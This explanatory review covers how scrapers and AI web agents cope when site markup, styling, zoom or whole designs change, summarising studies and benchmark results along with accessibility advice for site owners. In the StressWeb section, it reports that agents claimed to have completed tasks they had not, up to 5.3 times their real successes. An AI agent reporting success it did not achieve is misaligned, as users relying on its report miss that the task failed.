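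In its account of the ACES research, Columbia Business School asks how platforms will make money from rankings if position affects each agent differently. An advertiser who pays for the top left corner gets the best slot for GPT-4.1 but a mediocre one for Claude. Platforms could measure the effect for the main agents by randomly reordering similar products for a small share of visits. They could also state on the page how they sorted the list, which would at least give an agent a reason to use or ignore the order.

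When a language model simulates customers or judges which of two texts is better, an option that always comes first may lead only because of its position. Showing the options in both orders removes this advantage, but the results for each order should still be reported separately. Otherwise, if the model always picks the first option, the combined results would look like a tie. A pair of identical options is a useful control, because any consistent choice between them must come from position. With eight products, eight rotated orders are enough to put each product in each position once.

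Even when a test balances item positions, its average can be a poor forecast of sales, because most shops show many visitors much the same order rather than shuffling the items for each visitor. If the clip lamp is always in the top row, agents may buy it far more often than they did on average in the test.

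## What happens when the markup changes but the visible page does not?

The lamp shop can rebuild its page with new tags and class names without changing what visitors see. But a program that has stored the location of the floor lamp's price in the HTML may then find nothing there, or find another lamp's price. Programmers faced this problem long before language models could read web pages.

### Stored selectors

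In the 1990s, programmers who wanted data from a website wrote a small program for that site, with rules for finding each piece of data in the markup. Researchers called such a program a wrapper. "Scraper" is less confusing, because web developers also use "wrapper" for an extra element around other elements. A scraper for the floor lamp's price could use this XPath:

```
/html/body/ul/li[2]/span
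```

Starting from the top of the document, this path leads to the list, then to its second item, then to the `<span>` directly inside that item, which contains "$55". A more careful programmer could look for the lamp by name and the price by class:

```
//li[.//h3="Floor lamp"]//span[@class="price"]
```

The table shows what each path returns after three edits that don't change how the page looks.

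| Edit | Path by position | Path by name and class |
|---|---|---|
| Put a `<div>` around the contents of each card | Nothing | $55 |
| Add a hidden `<li>` at the start of the list | $30 | $55 |
| Rename the class `price` to `x7f` | $55 | Nothing |

Neither path survives all three edits. The worst result is the $30, because the scraper returns the desk lamp's price without an error.

Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2011), in *Wrapper Maintenance*, describe a system that detects broken scrapers and repairs them. It learns from earlier, correct output what each kind of data looks like. A street address, for example, usually starts with a number and a capitalised word. The system then compares new output with old output on features such as the number of items that match each pattern and their average length. If $e_i$ is the value expected for feature $i$ and $t_i$ is the value observed, it computes

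$$q = \sum_i \frac{(t_i - e_i)^2}{e_i}$$

and raises an alarm if $q$ is too large to be due to chance.

Lerman and colleagues monitored 27 scrapers from May 1999 to March 2000. Their system detected 35 of 37 changes and raised 13 false alarms. One false alarm came from a stock-price site, where most prices had fallen on the day the system learned the patterns and risen on the day of the test.

To repair a scraper, the system searches the new page for text that fits the old patterns. It groups the candidates by their place in the page's template and by the text next to them, picks the group most similar to the old data, and learns new rules from it. On ten sites, an average of 90% of the values that the repaired scrapers extracted were correct (precision), and they found an average of 80% of the correct values (recall). However, many of these tests used pages whose layout hadn't changed. On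 the five sites where it had, the repaired scrapers extracted no correct values for 5 of 23 fields.

Checking the format of the data also wouldn't catch the wrong lamp's price, since "$30" looks as much like a price as "$55" does.

A stored path can fail even if a site never changes its design. *XTreePath* (Cohen, Ding and Bagherjeiran, 2015) studied 117,422 pages from 75 websites, with each page about a single item such as a book or a university. Of the 231 fields studied, 116 needed more than one XPath, and book titles on the Barnes & Noble site needed 270. One common reason was that sites used different templates for different items. For example, a shop might add a graphic to products on sale, which shifts the elements around it.

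They measured this disorder with entropy. If path $x$ fits a share $p_x$ of a site's pages, the difficulty of a field is

$$H = -\sum_x p_x \ln p_x.$$

The entropy $H$ of the paths to a field is zero if one path fits every page. On the shop DeepDiscount, one path led to the author on 37% of pages and another on the remaining 63%, which gives an $H$ of about 0.66. Scrapers with ordinary XPaths tended to do worse on sites with higher entropy.

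XTreePath, their remedy, stores the part of the tree around the data as well as the path. If the path finds nothing, the program looks for the most similar part of the new tree. Two elements with different tags get a similarity of zero. Otherwise, the similarity of elements $a$ and $b$ is

$$S(a,b) = 1 + \frac{k}{8} + \max \sum S(a_i, b_j),$$

where $k$ is how many of the attributes class, style, id and name match, and the maximum is over all ways of pairing the children of $a$ with those of $b$ without changing their order.

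Suppose a page for a single lamp gets an extra `<div>` inside its card and a hidden `<span>` with a product code before the price. The old path finds nothing, so the program first looks for the element most similar to the old card. That element now contains two `<span>` elements, and the program picks the price, which scores an eighth of a point higher because its class is still `price`.

In a test with one example page per site, XTreePath tied with or beat a commercial scraping service on 12 of 17 sites. But it had trouble with elements that looked alike, and the three cards on the lamp page have the same structure, so their scores would tie. XTreePath also starts a repair only when the stored path finds nothing. After the shop adds a hidden `<li>`, the path still finds a price, so no repair would start and the scraper keeps returning $30.

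### Selectors written by language models

A language model that rereads the page on every visit doesn't need a stored path. After each of the three edits, "$55" is still in the same card as "Floor lamp", so a model can still match them. But processing the page each time costs money, and *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) points out that this cost grows in proportion to the number of tests and how often they run. A common way to reduce it is to have the model write a scraper once and then run the scraper without the model. The scraper relies on a stored selector, so the same three edits can break it.

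*Beyond BeautifulSoup* (Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang, 2026) compared the two approaches for users with little technical skill. In one, a language model wrote a script for the user to run. In the other, an agent read the site itself. The "complex" sites had features such as nested tables and class names that change.

| Method | 4 simple sites | 7 complex sites |
|---|---|---|
| Script using BeautifulSoup | 93% | 80% |
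| Script using Scrapy | 82% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an agent | 100% | 57% |
| Simular.ai as an agent | 100% | 100% |

Both agents did better than the scripts on simple pages, but Claude did worse than the BeautifulSoup scripts on complex pages. Reading a page afresh avoids outdated selectors, but the model can still misread the page. The two groups contain different websites, such as Wikipedia and CNN, so the differences between the columns can't be attributed to markup alone. A better test would edit the pages while keeping the scripts unchanged.

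*SCAFFOLD* (September 2026) tests a similar case with agents that learn skills. A skill is a short program that the agent writes after completing similar tasks, so it can repeat the steps without planning them again. For example, a skill might search a shop, sort the results by price and open the first one. If the program contains a selector for the search box, it can break just as a scraper can. *SCAFFOLD* instead stores a description such as "the search input", and a small vision-language model finds the matching element each time the skill runs.

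The test used the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the agent on WebArena's 812 tasks and shuffled id, class and data attributes on every page load. The table also shows two variants of SCAFFOLD that store selectors.

| System | Original pages | Shuffled attributes | Drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver | 29.1% | 24.7% | 4.4 | 85% |
| SkillRL | 31.6% | 27.6% | 4.0 | 87% |
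| SCAFFOLD | 42.7% | 40.6% | 2.1 | 95% |
| SCAFFOLD, stored selectors with a check | 42.5% | 40.1% | 2.4 | 94% |
| SCAFFOLD, stored selectors only | 41.2% | 33.5% | 7.7 | 81% |

The last row is the best evidence that stored selectors cause the problem, because it shows the same system with only the method of finding elements changed. On the original pages, stored selectors lowered the score by just 1.5 points and saved about seven model calls per completed task. A developer who tested only on those pages would probably consider them worthwhile.

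The comparison with the two rival systems is weaker. When the same tasks ran again a week later, SCAFFOLD's success rate fell by 1.3 points, SkillWeaver's by 2.6 and SkillRL's by 2.7, although WebArena's self-hosted sites barely change. Random delays of up to three seconds lowered their success rates by 1.8, 3.8 and 3.6 points, respectively. Because the rivals also lost more than SCAFFOLD in these two tests, their loss under shuffling may be only partly due to the attributes.

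The variant with a check works much like XTreePath. It stores the element's path in the accessibility tree along with its role, tag and text pattern. If the element at that path no longer matches these, the variant calls the vision-language model to find the right one. The variant made 62% fewer calls to that model with almost no loss of accuracy. It could still fail on the lamp page, where all three buttons have the same role, tag and text. If a hidden card shifted the path from the floor lamp's button to the desk lamp's, the wrong button would pass the check.

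SCAFFOLD also detects broken skills by checking after each run whether the skill had the intended effect. If it didn't, the system tries once more. If a skill succeeds in fewer than 60% of its last 20 uses, the system stops using it and relearns it from new examples, much as Lerman and colleagues' system relearned a scraper's rules.

*Beyond LLM-based test automation* cites work by Bajammal and Mesbah, who found that selectors based on accessibility roles broke much less often than those based on CSS classes. Developers can rename a class for any reason, but an element's role, such as "button", usually stays the same.

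### StressWeb: noisy markup and six other conditions

The agents in *StressWeb* (2026) received the page's current HTML at every step, along with the current screenshot, the two previous ones, and a record of their earlier actions. To act on an element, they could write a selector based on its text, class, id or other attributes, or fall back on coordinates.

The benchmark has 149 tasks on ten websites, which an automated system generated and people then checked. They include a shop, a calendar and an email service. Each of eight models attempted every task in seven conditions:

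- **Clean:** the site works normally.
- **DOM noise:** the markup contains split-up text, hidden or decoy elements, altered attributes and some encoded content.
- **Visual disorder:** text changes size, and elements rotate or move.
- **Failed actions:** clicks and typing fail at random, with a probability of 0.35.
- **Pop-ups:** windows interrupt the task.
- **Double click, announced:** some elements need a double click, and a notice on the page explains this.
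- **Double click, unannounced:** the same rule applies without the notice.

Scripts checked the page after each action, and each score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly.

| Model | Clean | DOM noise | Visual disorder | Failed actions | Pop-ups | Double click, announced | Double click, unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 57.9 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 50.3 | 38.3 | 33.7 |
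| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 55.2 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 49.0 | 39.4 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 45.2 | 31.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 39.8 | 29.0 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 51.5 | 41.6 | 47.7 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7 | 49.2 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 40.9 | 26.5 | 24.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7 | 42.1 | 38.3 | 40.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 38.5 | 39.7 | 38.5 | 26.0 | 24.1 |
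| Mean of the models | 53.9 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 46.1 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 26.2 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The text of *StressWeb* has a clean mean of 54.3, but the scores in its table average 53.9.

DOM noise had the smallest effect, with an average drop of 4 points and a range from 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.9 for GPT-5.2. A drop of this size could be chance for any one model, but all eight models did worse, so noisy markup probably does some harm. Visual disorder caused about twice as large a drop, and the unannounced double-click rule for buttons caused a drop of nearly 28 points.

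The 4-point loss is a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary markup changes. It may overstate the effect because decoys and encoded text go beyond what a normal rebuild does to a page. But the models also had screenshots, so they could read a label on the screen even if the markup split it into pieces. An agent that reads only HTML might have lost more. *StressWeb* doesn't report separate scores for each kind of noise, so it's unclear whether the decoys, the split text or the attributes caused the loss.

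People don't read the markup, so their 100% score under DOM noise shows that the sites still worked, but not that the noisy HTML was easy to understand. The human scores are more informative for the visual and double-click conditions, because people experienced those changes directly. They needed about 8 steps with the double-click rule, compared with 7 on the clean sites. The models needed 49 to 80 steps even on the clean sites.

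Many of the extra steps were repetitions. On the clean sites, agents took the same action at least twice in a row in 58.4% of runs. That share rose to 61.7% with DOM noise and to 96.0% with the unannounced double-click rule, and one agent repeated an action 92 times in a row.

The agents also claimed to have completed tasks that they hadn't. This happened on the clean sites, and the disturbances made it worse. In the worst case, with a changed click rule, agents claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved. A user who relies on an agent's report may therefore not learn that a change to the site has broken the task. Checking the site's records afterwards, such as the order history, is more reliable.

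### Missing roles, names and states

A markup change can do more harm when it removes information than when it adds noise. Browsers normally work out an element's role from its tag, so a `<div>` styled as a button usually appears in the accessibility tree only as text. If the lamp shop builds all three of its buttons this way, an agent that receives only interactive elements has nothing to click in any of the cards.

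An element can also keep its role but lose its name. Suppose each button shows only a picture of a cart and gets its name from an attribute such as `aria-label="Add floor lamp to cart"`. This attribute is part of ARIA, a set of HTML attributes that describe roles, names and states to screen readers. If a developer deletes these attributes, the page looks the same, but the tree contains three buttons without names. An element's state can also be missing from the tree. For example, a custom checkbox may show a tick while the tree has no record of whether it is on or off.

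Such defects are common, including on new sites. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) tested 90 websites that AI coding agents had built with 30 combinations of agent, model and settings. Buttons without names appeared in 8 of the 30 combinations, and menus or grids with faulty ARIA appeared in 6. The average site had about 80 accessibility violations, though many, such as poor colour contrast, wouldn't affect an agent that reads the accessibility tree.

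Few studies have measured how much these defects hurt agents. The most detailed, *Affora* (Gao, 2026), tested sixty kinds of interface component, such as menus and date pickers, built in plain HTML and with eight popular component libraries. The tasks were the same in every version. A mid-sized model completed 91% of them with plain HTML, 87% with Tailwind, 86% with Bootstrap, and 68% with MUI, the lowest score. It completed 76% with React Aria, a library designed for accessibility, so following accessibility conventions wasn't enough for this model to match its plain HTML score.

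Gao attributes most of the failures to three things: choices that appear only after a click, roles or states that are hard to work out from the markup, and results that leave little trace on the page. A dropdown menu can be accessible to a screen-reader user who opens it but still give an agent no sign of its options. Vardanyan observed a similar problem in practice, where agents couldn't tell which control would open a hidden dropdown or date picker.

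Gao then repaired a set of faulty components in two stages. Correcting the roles, names and other semantics raised the success rate from 43% to 67%. Making the choices and the current state available in the markup then raised it to 90%. A site that fixes only its roles and labels may therefore get only about half of the improvement.

A third experiment, which has the most convincing design, used the Magento shop from WebArena. Gao introduced a specific defect into working components, ran three models, then repaired the defect and ran the models again.

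| Version of the shop | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original | 33 of 216 (15%) |
| With the defect | 16 of 216 (7%) |
| After the repair | 34 of 216 (16%) |

The defect halved the number of successes, and the repair restored them. Tasks that didn't involve the altered components showed no consistent change. In a separate comparison, rewriting components that were already sound left the number of completed tasks unchanged at 7 of 40.

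The largest effect came from hidden radio buttons. Browsers draw radio buttons as plain circles, so designers often hide them and style their labels as boxes for choosing a size or colour. On WebShop, an older benchmark shop, this left agents unable to choose product options. They earned full marks in only 9 of 117 attempts, and Gao's published rules didn't change that number because they didn't cover hidden radio buttons. After Gao added a rule that did, the agents earned full marks in 80. Gao wrote this rule in response to the failure, so the result shows how much hidden buttons can hurt agents' performance, but not how well the rules work on unfamiliar sites.

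These experiments have a single author, who also designed the system they support. The models were small or mid-sized, and the ones named were ChatGPT 5.6 Luna and Terra, both on a low reasoning setting. A stronger model with a screenshot could probably work around some of the defects, for instance by clicking on the text of a fake button. No published study seems to have removed roles and labels one at a time and tested the strongest models of late 2026 on the resulting pages.

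*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (Elnaffar and Rashidi, 2026) reports a larger gain. The study used two versions of a shop with the same products, prices and checkout. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, all running in Browser Use, fully completed 49.3% of tasks on the ordinary version and 89.3% on the "agent-ready" one. But besides better labels, the agent-ready version also had product data in separate files, pages of evidence for product claims, and clearer information about what each product was for.

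The task-level results suggest that the extra data mattered more than the labels. The largest gains were in extracting product details, which rose from 23.3% to 100%, and comparing products, which rose from 16.7% to 93.3%. Better button labels wouldn't explain much of either gain. The evidence is also thinner than the total of 300 runs suggests, because the runs covered only five tasks, each repeated ten times with each of three models on each site.

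*A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) compares agents with sighted, blind and low-vision people on 60 everyday computer tasks. According to SitePoint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 78% of the tasks under normal conditions and 42% when it could use only the keyboard. The researchers restricted how the agent worked but didn't change the pages, so the drop shows that the agent was bad at using a keyboard alone. It can't be used to estimate the harm from missing labels.

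Benchmarks that use well-made sites may also understate the problem. *Region4Web* (2026), which divides the accessibility tree into regions, used WebArena partly because its sites have consistently good trees. The paper lists pages with poor markup or content drawn on a canvas as a limitation. An agent that does well on WebArena could do much worse on an online shop full of clickable `<div>` elements.

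### Advice to site owners

Google's guide by Kulikowski and More recommends using real `<button>` and `<a>` elements. If a developer has to use a `<div>`, the guide recommends giving it a role and making it reachable with the keyboard. It also advises tying labels to their fields with `for`, keeping clickable elements larger than 8 square pixels, and making the mouse pointer change over anything clickable, since some agents use this as a clue. The guide doesn't report any experiments, so it doesn't show how much each step helps. Gao's results support the advice about real elements, as does Nitu and colleagues' finding that agents began to click banners only after the markup included a real button or a text description.

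Adding more ARIA to existing elements is a less certain remedy. When Gao added ARIA and structured data to a set of faulty pages, agents completed 45 of 60 tasks, against 46 without the additions. They completed all 60 when the components were rewritten to include the missing choices and states in the page, and also when the agent was given a separate file of written instructions. The pages in this test may have lacked something that labels couldn't supply. Adding a role should help on a page whose only fault is that the role is missing.

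In *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, Roselli (2025) objects to the advice for another reason. Many sites already use ARIA wrongly, and a wrong role or label can mislead a screen-reader user more than a missing one. Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site* (2026) reports that web accessibility got worse in 2026 for the first time in six years, which Roselli attributes partly to misuse of ARIA. In a June 2026 update, Roselli predicted that this misuse would keep growing because Google now tells developers, in the documentation for its testing tool Lighthouse, that agents rely mainly on the accessibility tree.

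Not all agents rely on the labels in a page's markup, since several of the best-known ones work mainly from screenshots. A developer who assumes they all do might add labels written for agents, full of product names and sales phrases. A blind customer using a screen reader would then have to listen to all of that before reaching the "Add to cart" button. A plain `<button>` with a short visible label avoids this because it gives people and agents the same name.

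## What happens when the page looks different or the whole site is redesigned?

When a visitor to the lamp shop zooms out to 70%, the HTML stays the same, and the accessibility tree usually does too. An agent that reads only text gets the same input as before, but one that works from screenshots gets a picture in which every button is smaller and in a different place. A redesign changes both the picture and the code, and often the steps needed to complete a task.

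### Zoom, small text and new styles

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how changes in appearance affect grounding. They started from 390 steps recorded on real websites, such as clicking a particular button, and rendered each saved page in four ways:

- unedited
- with the whole page scaled to 70%
- with the text at 80% of its size, but no smaller than 11 pixels
- in a new visual theme, with the buttons in a shuffled order

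The model got one screenshot and one instruction, and had to say where to click. Half of the instructions named the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), and the other half gave its position relative to a neighbouring element ("Click on the button above 'Email'").

All three models had 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL is a general vision-language model, UI-TARS-1.5 is that model trained further on screen tasks, and GTA1 builds on UI-TARS-1.5. Each model answered every instruction with and without written reasoning. This gives 12 comparisons for each edit, or 4,680 matched pairs.

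| Edit | Outcomes worse | Outcomes better | Flip rate | Net drop (points) | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 | 9 of 12 |
| New theme, shuffled buttons | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 | 0 of 12 |

The zoom and the new theme changed almost the same number of outcomes, but only the zoom worsened twice as many as it improved. It caused a net drop of 3 to 8 points, depending on the model and the type of instruction.

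The split of 378 to 320 for the new theme is borderline evidence of a net loss. If all the pairs were independent, McNemar's statistic would be 4.7, a little above the 5% threshold, but the 12 comparisons reuse the same 390 steps, so the evidence is weaker than that. More important in practice, about one click in seven had a different outcome after the restyling, even though the average barely changed. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs on the unedited screenshots.

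Restyling changed about 20% of outcomes for the spatial instructions and 10% for the named targets. Some of the changes for spatial instructions may come from the instructions themselves. The program wrote them after editing the page, so shuffling the buttons could change which neighbour an instruction mentioned.

### Remembered positions

The table shows the effect of the zoom for each model, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning.

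| Model | Named target: original → zoomed | Spatial instruction: original → zoomed |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% → 89.2% | 65.8% → 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% → 83.6% | 45.0% → 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% → 84.9% | 35.0% → 29.6% |

Even on the unedited pages, accuracy was 27 to 56 points lower when the instruction gave the target's position instead of its name, which shows how poorly these models used the layout. This would matter a great deal on the lamp page, where all three buttons read "Add to cart" and only their positions distinguish them in a screenshot.

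Wang and colleagues think the models have learned where things usually are, at one fixed scale, and not how elements relate to each other. For example, a model that has seen thousands of pages with a "Basket" button near the top right corner can correctly follow the instruction to click "Basket" by matching the word and looking in the usual place, without comparing any elements. Neither shortcut works for "the button below $55", because "$55" is the text of a neighbouring element and a button below a price has no usual place on the screen. The model has to find the price and then look underneath it.

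Zooming the page would also hurt a model that relies on remembered positions. If the page shrinks to 70% of its size towards the top left corner, a button centred at (1000, 500) moves to (700, 350), and a click at the old spot misses its centre by more than 300 pixels. Wang and colleagues saw clicks of this kind but don't report how many.

A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that the targets are smaller. At 70% zoom, a button of 100 by 40 pixels shrinks to 70 by 28, about half its former area, so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss. But if size were the only cause, the models should have lost about the same share of their correct clicks on both types of instruction. They lost 4 to 7% of them for named targets and 11 to 15% for spatial instructions. This fits the idea that the models are bad at relative position, although any disturbance may more easily change an answer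 that was already uncertain.

The restyled pages fit the explanation less well, because shuffling the buttons also moved targets away from their usual places but did little net harm. Perhaps most shuffles only swapped nearby buttons, or moved some targets into more familiar places. A better test would move elements without resizing them and count how many misses land on the old position.

Written reasoning narrowed UI-TARS-1.5's gap between named and spatial targets from 63 points to 49, so the model could extract at least some of the spatial information when it worked step by step. But reasoning made GTA1 worse on both types of instruction. None of the three models was among the strongest even in April 2026. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their renderings do not resemble anything a real website would publish.

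### Newer models on altered pages

Restyling did much less harm in a September 2026 test by Gao, who used two newer models, ChatGPT 5.6 Luna and Terra. Gao built five interface components in sixteen visual themes and six layouts, without changing the roles, names or states in the markup. When the models read the DOM, they completed 99.5% of the tasks with the themed components, the same as with plain browser controls. When they worked from screenshots with numbered elements, they completed 92%, compared with 94% with the plain controls.

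The DOM result is unsurprising, because a new theme changes little of the text that the model reads. The screenshot result is more informative, but the tasks were short, and the models did not have to give coordinates because they could use the numbers. The 7-billion-parameter models got worse at giving coordinates after the zoom. Gao therefore warns against applying the result to agents that work from bare screenshots.

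In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested complete agents on 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. They saved copies of sites such as Amazon, the BBC and YouTube and added 39 kinds of disturbance to them. Six agents ran on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's computer-use agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent tried every task three times on the clean version and three times on the disturbed one. A task counted as completed on either version if at least one of the three attempts on that version succeeded.

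| Type of disturbance | Share of completed tasks lost | Change in the agent's path |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 16.0% | 1.15 |
| Behavioural (how controls respond) | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Logical (misleading or contradictory content) | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Temporal (delays and interruptions) | 35.3% | 1.06 |

Visual disturbances reduced completion the least but changed the agents' paths the most. The last column counts the steps that an agent added, dropped or replaced compared with its run on the clean page, divided by the number of steps in that clean run. A value of 1.15 means that the agent made more changes than the clean run had steps. Even when both runs succeeded, the average over all disturbances was 0.81. The study doesn't compare two clean runs, so its results don't show how much of the difference is ordinary variation between runs.

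The visual category includes style changes such as smaller fonts, tighter line spacing and low-contrast text, but also cookie banners and videos that cover the page. Turning a page grey and blurry had almost no effect on completion, while embedding one page as a window inside another was among the changes that cut it to zero. The 16% therefore combines the effects of harmless restyling and severe obstruction. It also misses some of the harm, because a task counts as completed if the agent succeeds at least once in three attempts, so an agent that falls from three successes to one appears unaffected.

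Both studies suggest that newer models cope well with many changes of colour, font and theme. Neither reports a result for browser zoom, although Wu and colleagues tested smaller fonts, which imitate one of its effects. In StressWeb's visual disorder condition, where elements rotate or move, eight models scored an average of 8 points lower.

### One website in six versions

To test whole redesigns, Ishmam and Marino built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces. The first five imitate the web design of successive periods from around 2000 to 2025, and the sixth is plain and minimal. The articles, the products and the 231 goals are the same in every version. One goal is to find out how many sound bars cost less than $150. The training set uses 128 goals, and the other 103 are for testing.

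The table shows the success rates, in percent, of two open models from 2025 that were not trained on these sites. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Model and input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Best minus worst | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 7.4 | 24.3 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 | 23.0 |
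| Qwen-3 VL 8B, set-of-marks | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, screenshot | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B, HTML | 13.3 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 19.7 | 7.2 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 | 6.5 | 18.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B, set-of-marks | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
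| Gemma-3 12B, screenshot | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 8.8 |

With set-of-marks, the gap between Qwen's best and worst versions was 18.8 points, more than twice the gap with either form of text. Since the model was the same in each case, the form of the input must account for the difference. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents that use images are more vulnerable to redesigns, probably because a site's appearance changes more over the years than its markup does.

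Part of the gaps for text may be due to chance. If all six versions were equally hard, random variation alone could separate the best and worst scores by up to about six points on average, which is too little to explain a gap of 18.8 points.

Nearly all of Qwen's trouble with set-of-marks came from the three oldest designs, which imitate the encyclopedia up to 2004, the news site up to 2015 and the shop up to 2014. Across the last three versions, the gap was 7.2 points with set-of-marks, 6.8 with HTML and 8.1 with the accessibility tree. The test therefore gives little reason to expect that another modern redesign would hurt Qwen's performance more with images than with text.

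The old pages also differ in more than appearance. On the first version of the encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and accepts only exact titles, and long articles have no table of contents. In the fifth version of the news site, an agent has to click an icon before it can type a search. Ishmam and Marino show an agent getting stuck on a pop-up advertisement in the fifth version of the shop. Early versions of the shop put product details on separate pages, whereas later ones use tabs. Some of these differences change how the site works, so the benchmark tests adaptation to a whole redesign, not only robustness to changes in structure.

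The search box's position at the bottom of the page may explain some of the difference between agents working from text and those working from images. The browser window in these tests is 1,280 by 720 pixels, far too short to show a whole encyclopedia article, so only the agents working from images had to scroll to find the box. Several never scrolled and clicked on random parts of the page instead. The size of the window caused these failures as much as the appearance of the page did.

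The near-zero scores with plain screenshots are weak evidence about the effect of redesigns. Qwen completed only 0.6% of the tasks, so a redesign could hardly lower its score. The agents also need an element's number to click or type, and plain screenshots don't show these numbers. This probably caused many of the failures, and it makes the results a poor guide to how agents that click by coordinates would perform.

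People completed 97.1% of the goals in every version, but the six figures are not separate measurements. Participants tried each task in one randomly chosen version, then repeated in all six versions only the tasks they had failed and some of the harder ones. The result is good evidence that the tasks were possible in every version, including the old designs, but weaker evidence that people found every version equally easy.

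Ishmam and Marino also report a "flip rate", the share of goals that an agent completes in at least one version and fails in at least one other. For the text model Qwen-3 4B, reading the accessibility tree, it was 75%. A rate this high does not necessarily mean that the agent is very sensitive to design, because chance alone can produce many flips over six attempts. An agent with a 20% chance of completing any goal, whatever the version, would have a flip rate of about 74%.

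A redesign can also help agents. The "agent-ready" shop that Elnaffar and Rashidi built raised success and cut the average number of steps by 30%, though its extra product data may account for part of that reduction.

### Is it safer to rely on the picture or the markup?

Yutori, a company that builds web agents, takes the opposite view to Ishmam and Marino. Its *The bitter lesson for web agents* argues that agents generalise better if they use a page visually, as people do, because developers write the code behind similar-looking pages in many different ways.

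One of its examples is a shop that sells cubes of osmium, a rare metal. The largest cube was sold out, and the menu of sizes showed this to visitors. But scripts produced the "Sold Out" label, and the menu's entries in the DOM listed only the sizes. ChatGPT, which Yutori treats as a text-based reader here, got the answer wrong. The server's HTML included the stock figures, but inside a script block, which many filters delete.

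Another example is the "Export BibTeX Citation" button on arXiv, a site for research papers. The button is a `<span>`, a generic text element, with no role or click attribute. The mouse pointer changes shape only when it is over the button. A widely used program for listing clickable elements therefore leaves the button out, although any visitor can see it.

Yutori also compared 250 websites that its agents had visited. A model turned each site's DOM and screenshot into numerical representations, and Yutori measured how far each site was from its ten nearest neighbours. None of the 20 sites with the most unusual DOMs looked especially unusual. This supports the claim that pages with strange code often look ordinary, but it doesn't show how often such code causes an agent to fail. Yutori gives no success rates for the two kinds of agent on the same tasks, and it has a commercial interest in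 how they compare.

The two sides are mostly talking about different changes. Yutori compares many websites at about the same time, while Ishmam and Marino compare the same websites in many periods. In 2026 the lamp shop and a rival may look almost alike but have completely different markup, which gives an advantage to an agent that reads images. The lamp shop of 2001 would look nothing like today's, but its HTML would probably also list each lamp's name, price and button together, which gives an advantage to an agent that reads text.

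The three sites in the benchmark also have few of the faults that Yutori describes. One team built them all on the same software, with tidy front-end code. If the search button on the news site had been an unlabelled `<span>`, the text agents could have lost much of their lead. But some of Yutori's examples are problems with a particular tool, not with markup in general. In one, a basketball score on nba.com is missing from the HTML the server sends and arrives a fraction of a second later. An agent that reads the live DOM after the page has loaded would find it.

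The task matters too. Ishmam and Marino had people label whether visual information would help with each goal, and 74.5% of the goals needed only text. The share was lowest in the shop, at 62.5%, because some questions there are about a product's colour or the words printed on it. Counting phrases in a long article is easier for a model that receives the whole article, but a model that can see the page has the advantage in finding a place on a map. Yutori's sample includes a San Francisco planning site that draws its map on a canvas, which text agents can't read.

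Differences between models are just as large. With set-of-marks, Qwen-3 VL 8B and Gemma-3 12B had nearly the same overall success, 11.9% and 11.0%, but the gap between versions was 18.8 points for Qwen and 7.4 for Gemma. Both models were clearly less successful with images than with HTML, but only Qwen's gap became much larger in percentage points. Gemma's gap was almost the same with both, though its relative loss was greater with images. Its score on the worst version was half of its best with set-of-marks and about two thirds of its best with HTML.

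Agents that read text aren't always stable either. The text-only model Qwen-3 4B Thinking scored 29.2% with HTML, more than any of the vision models, and its scores varied by 5.8 points between versions. But text agents became brittle when Ishmam and Marino fine-tuned them on a single version.

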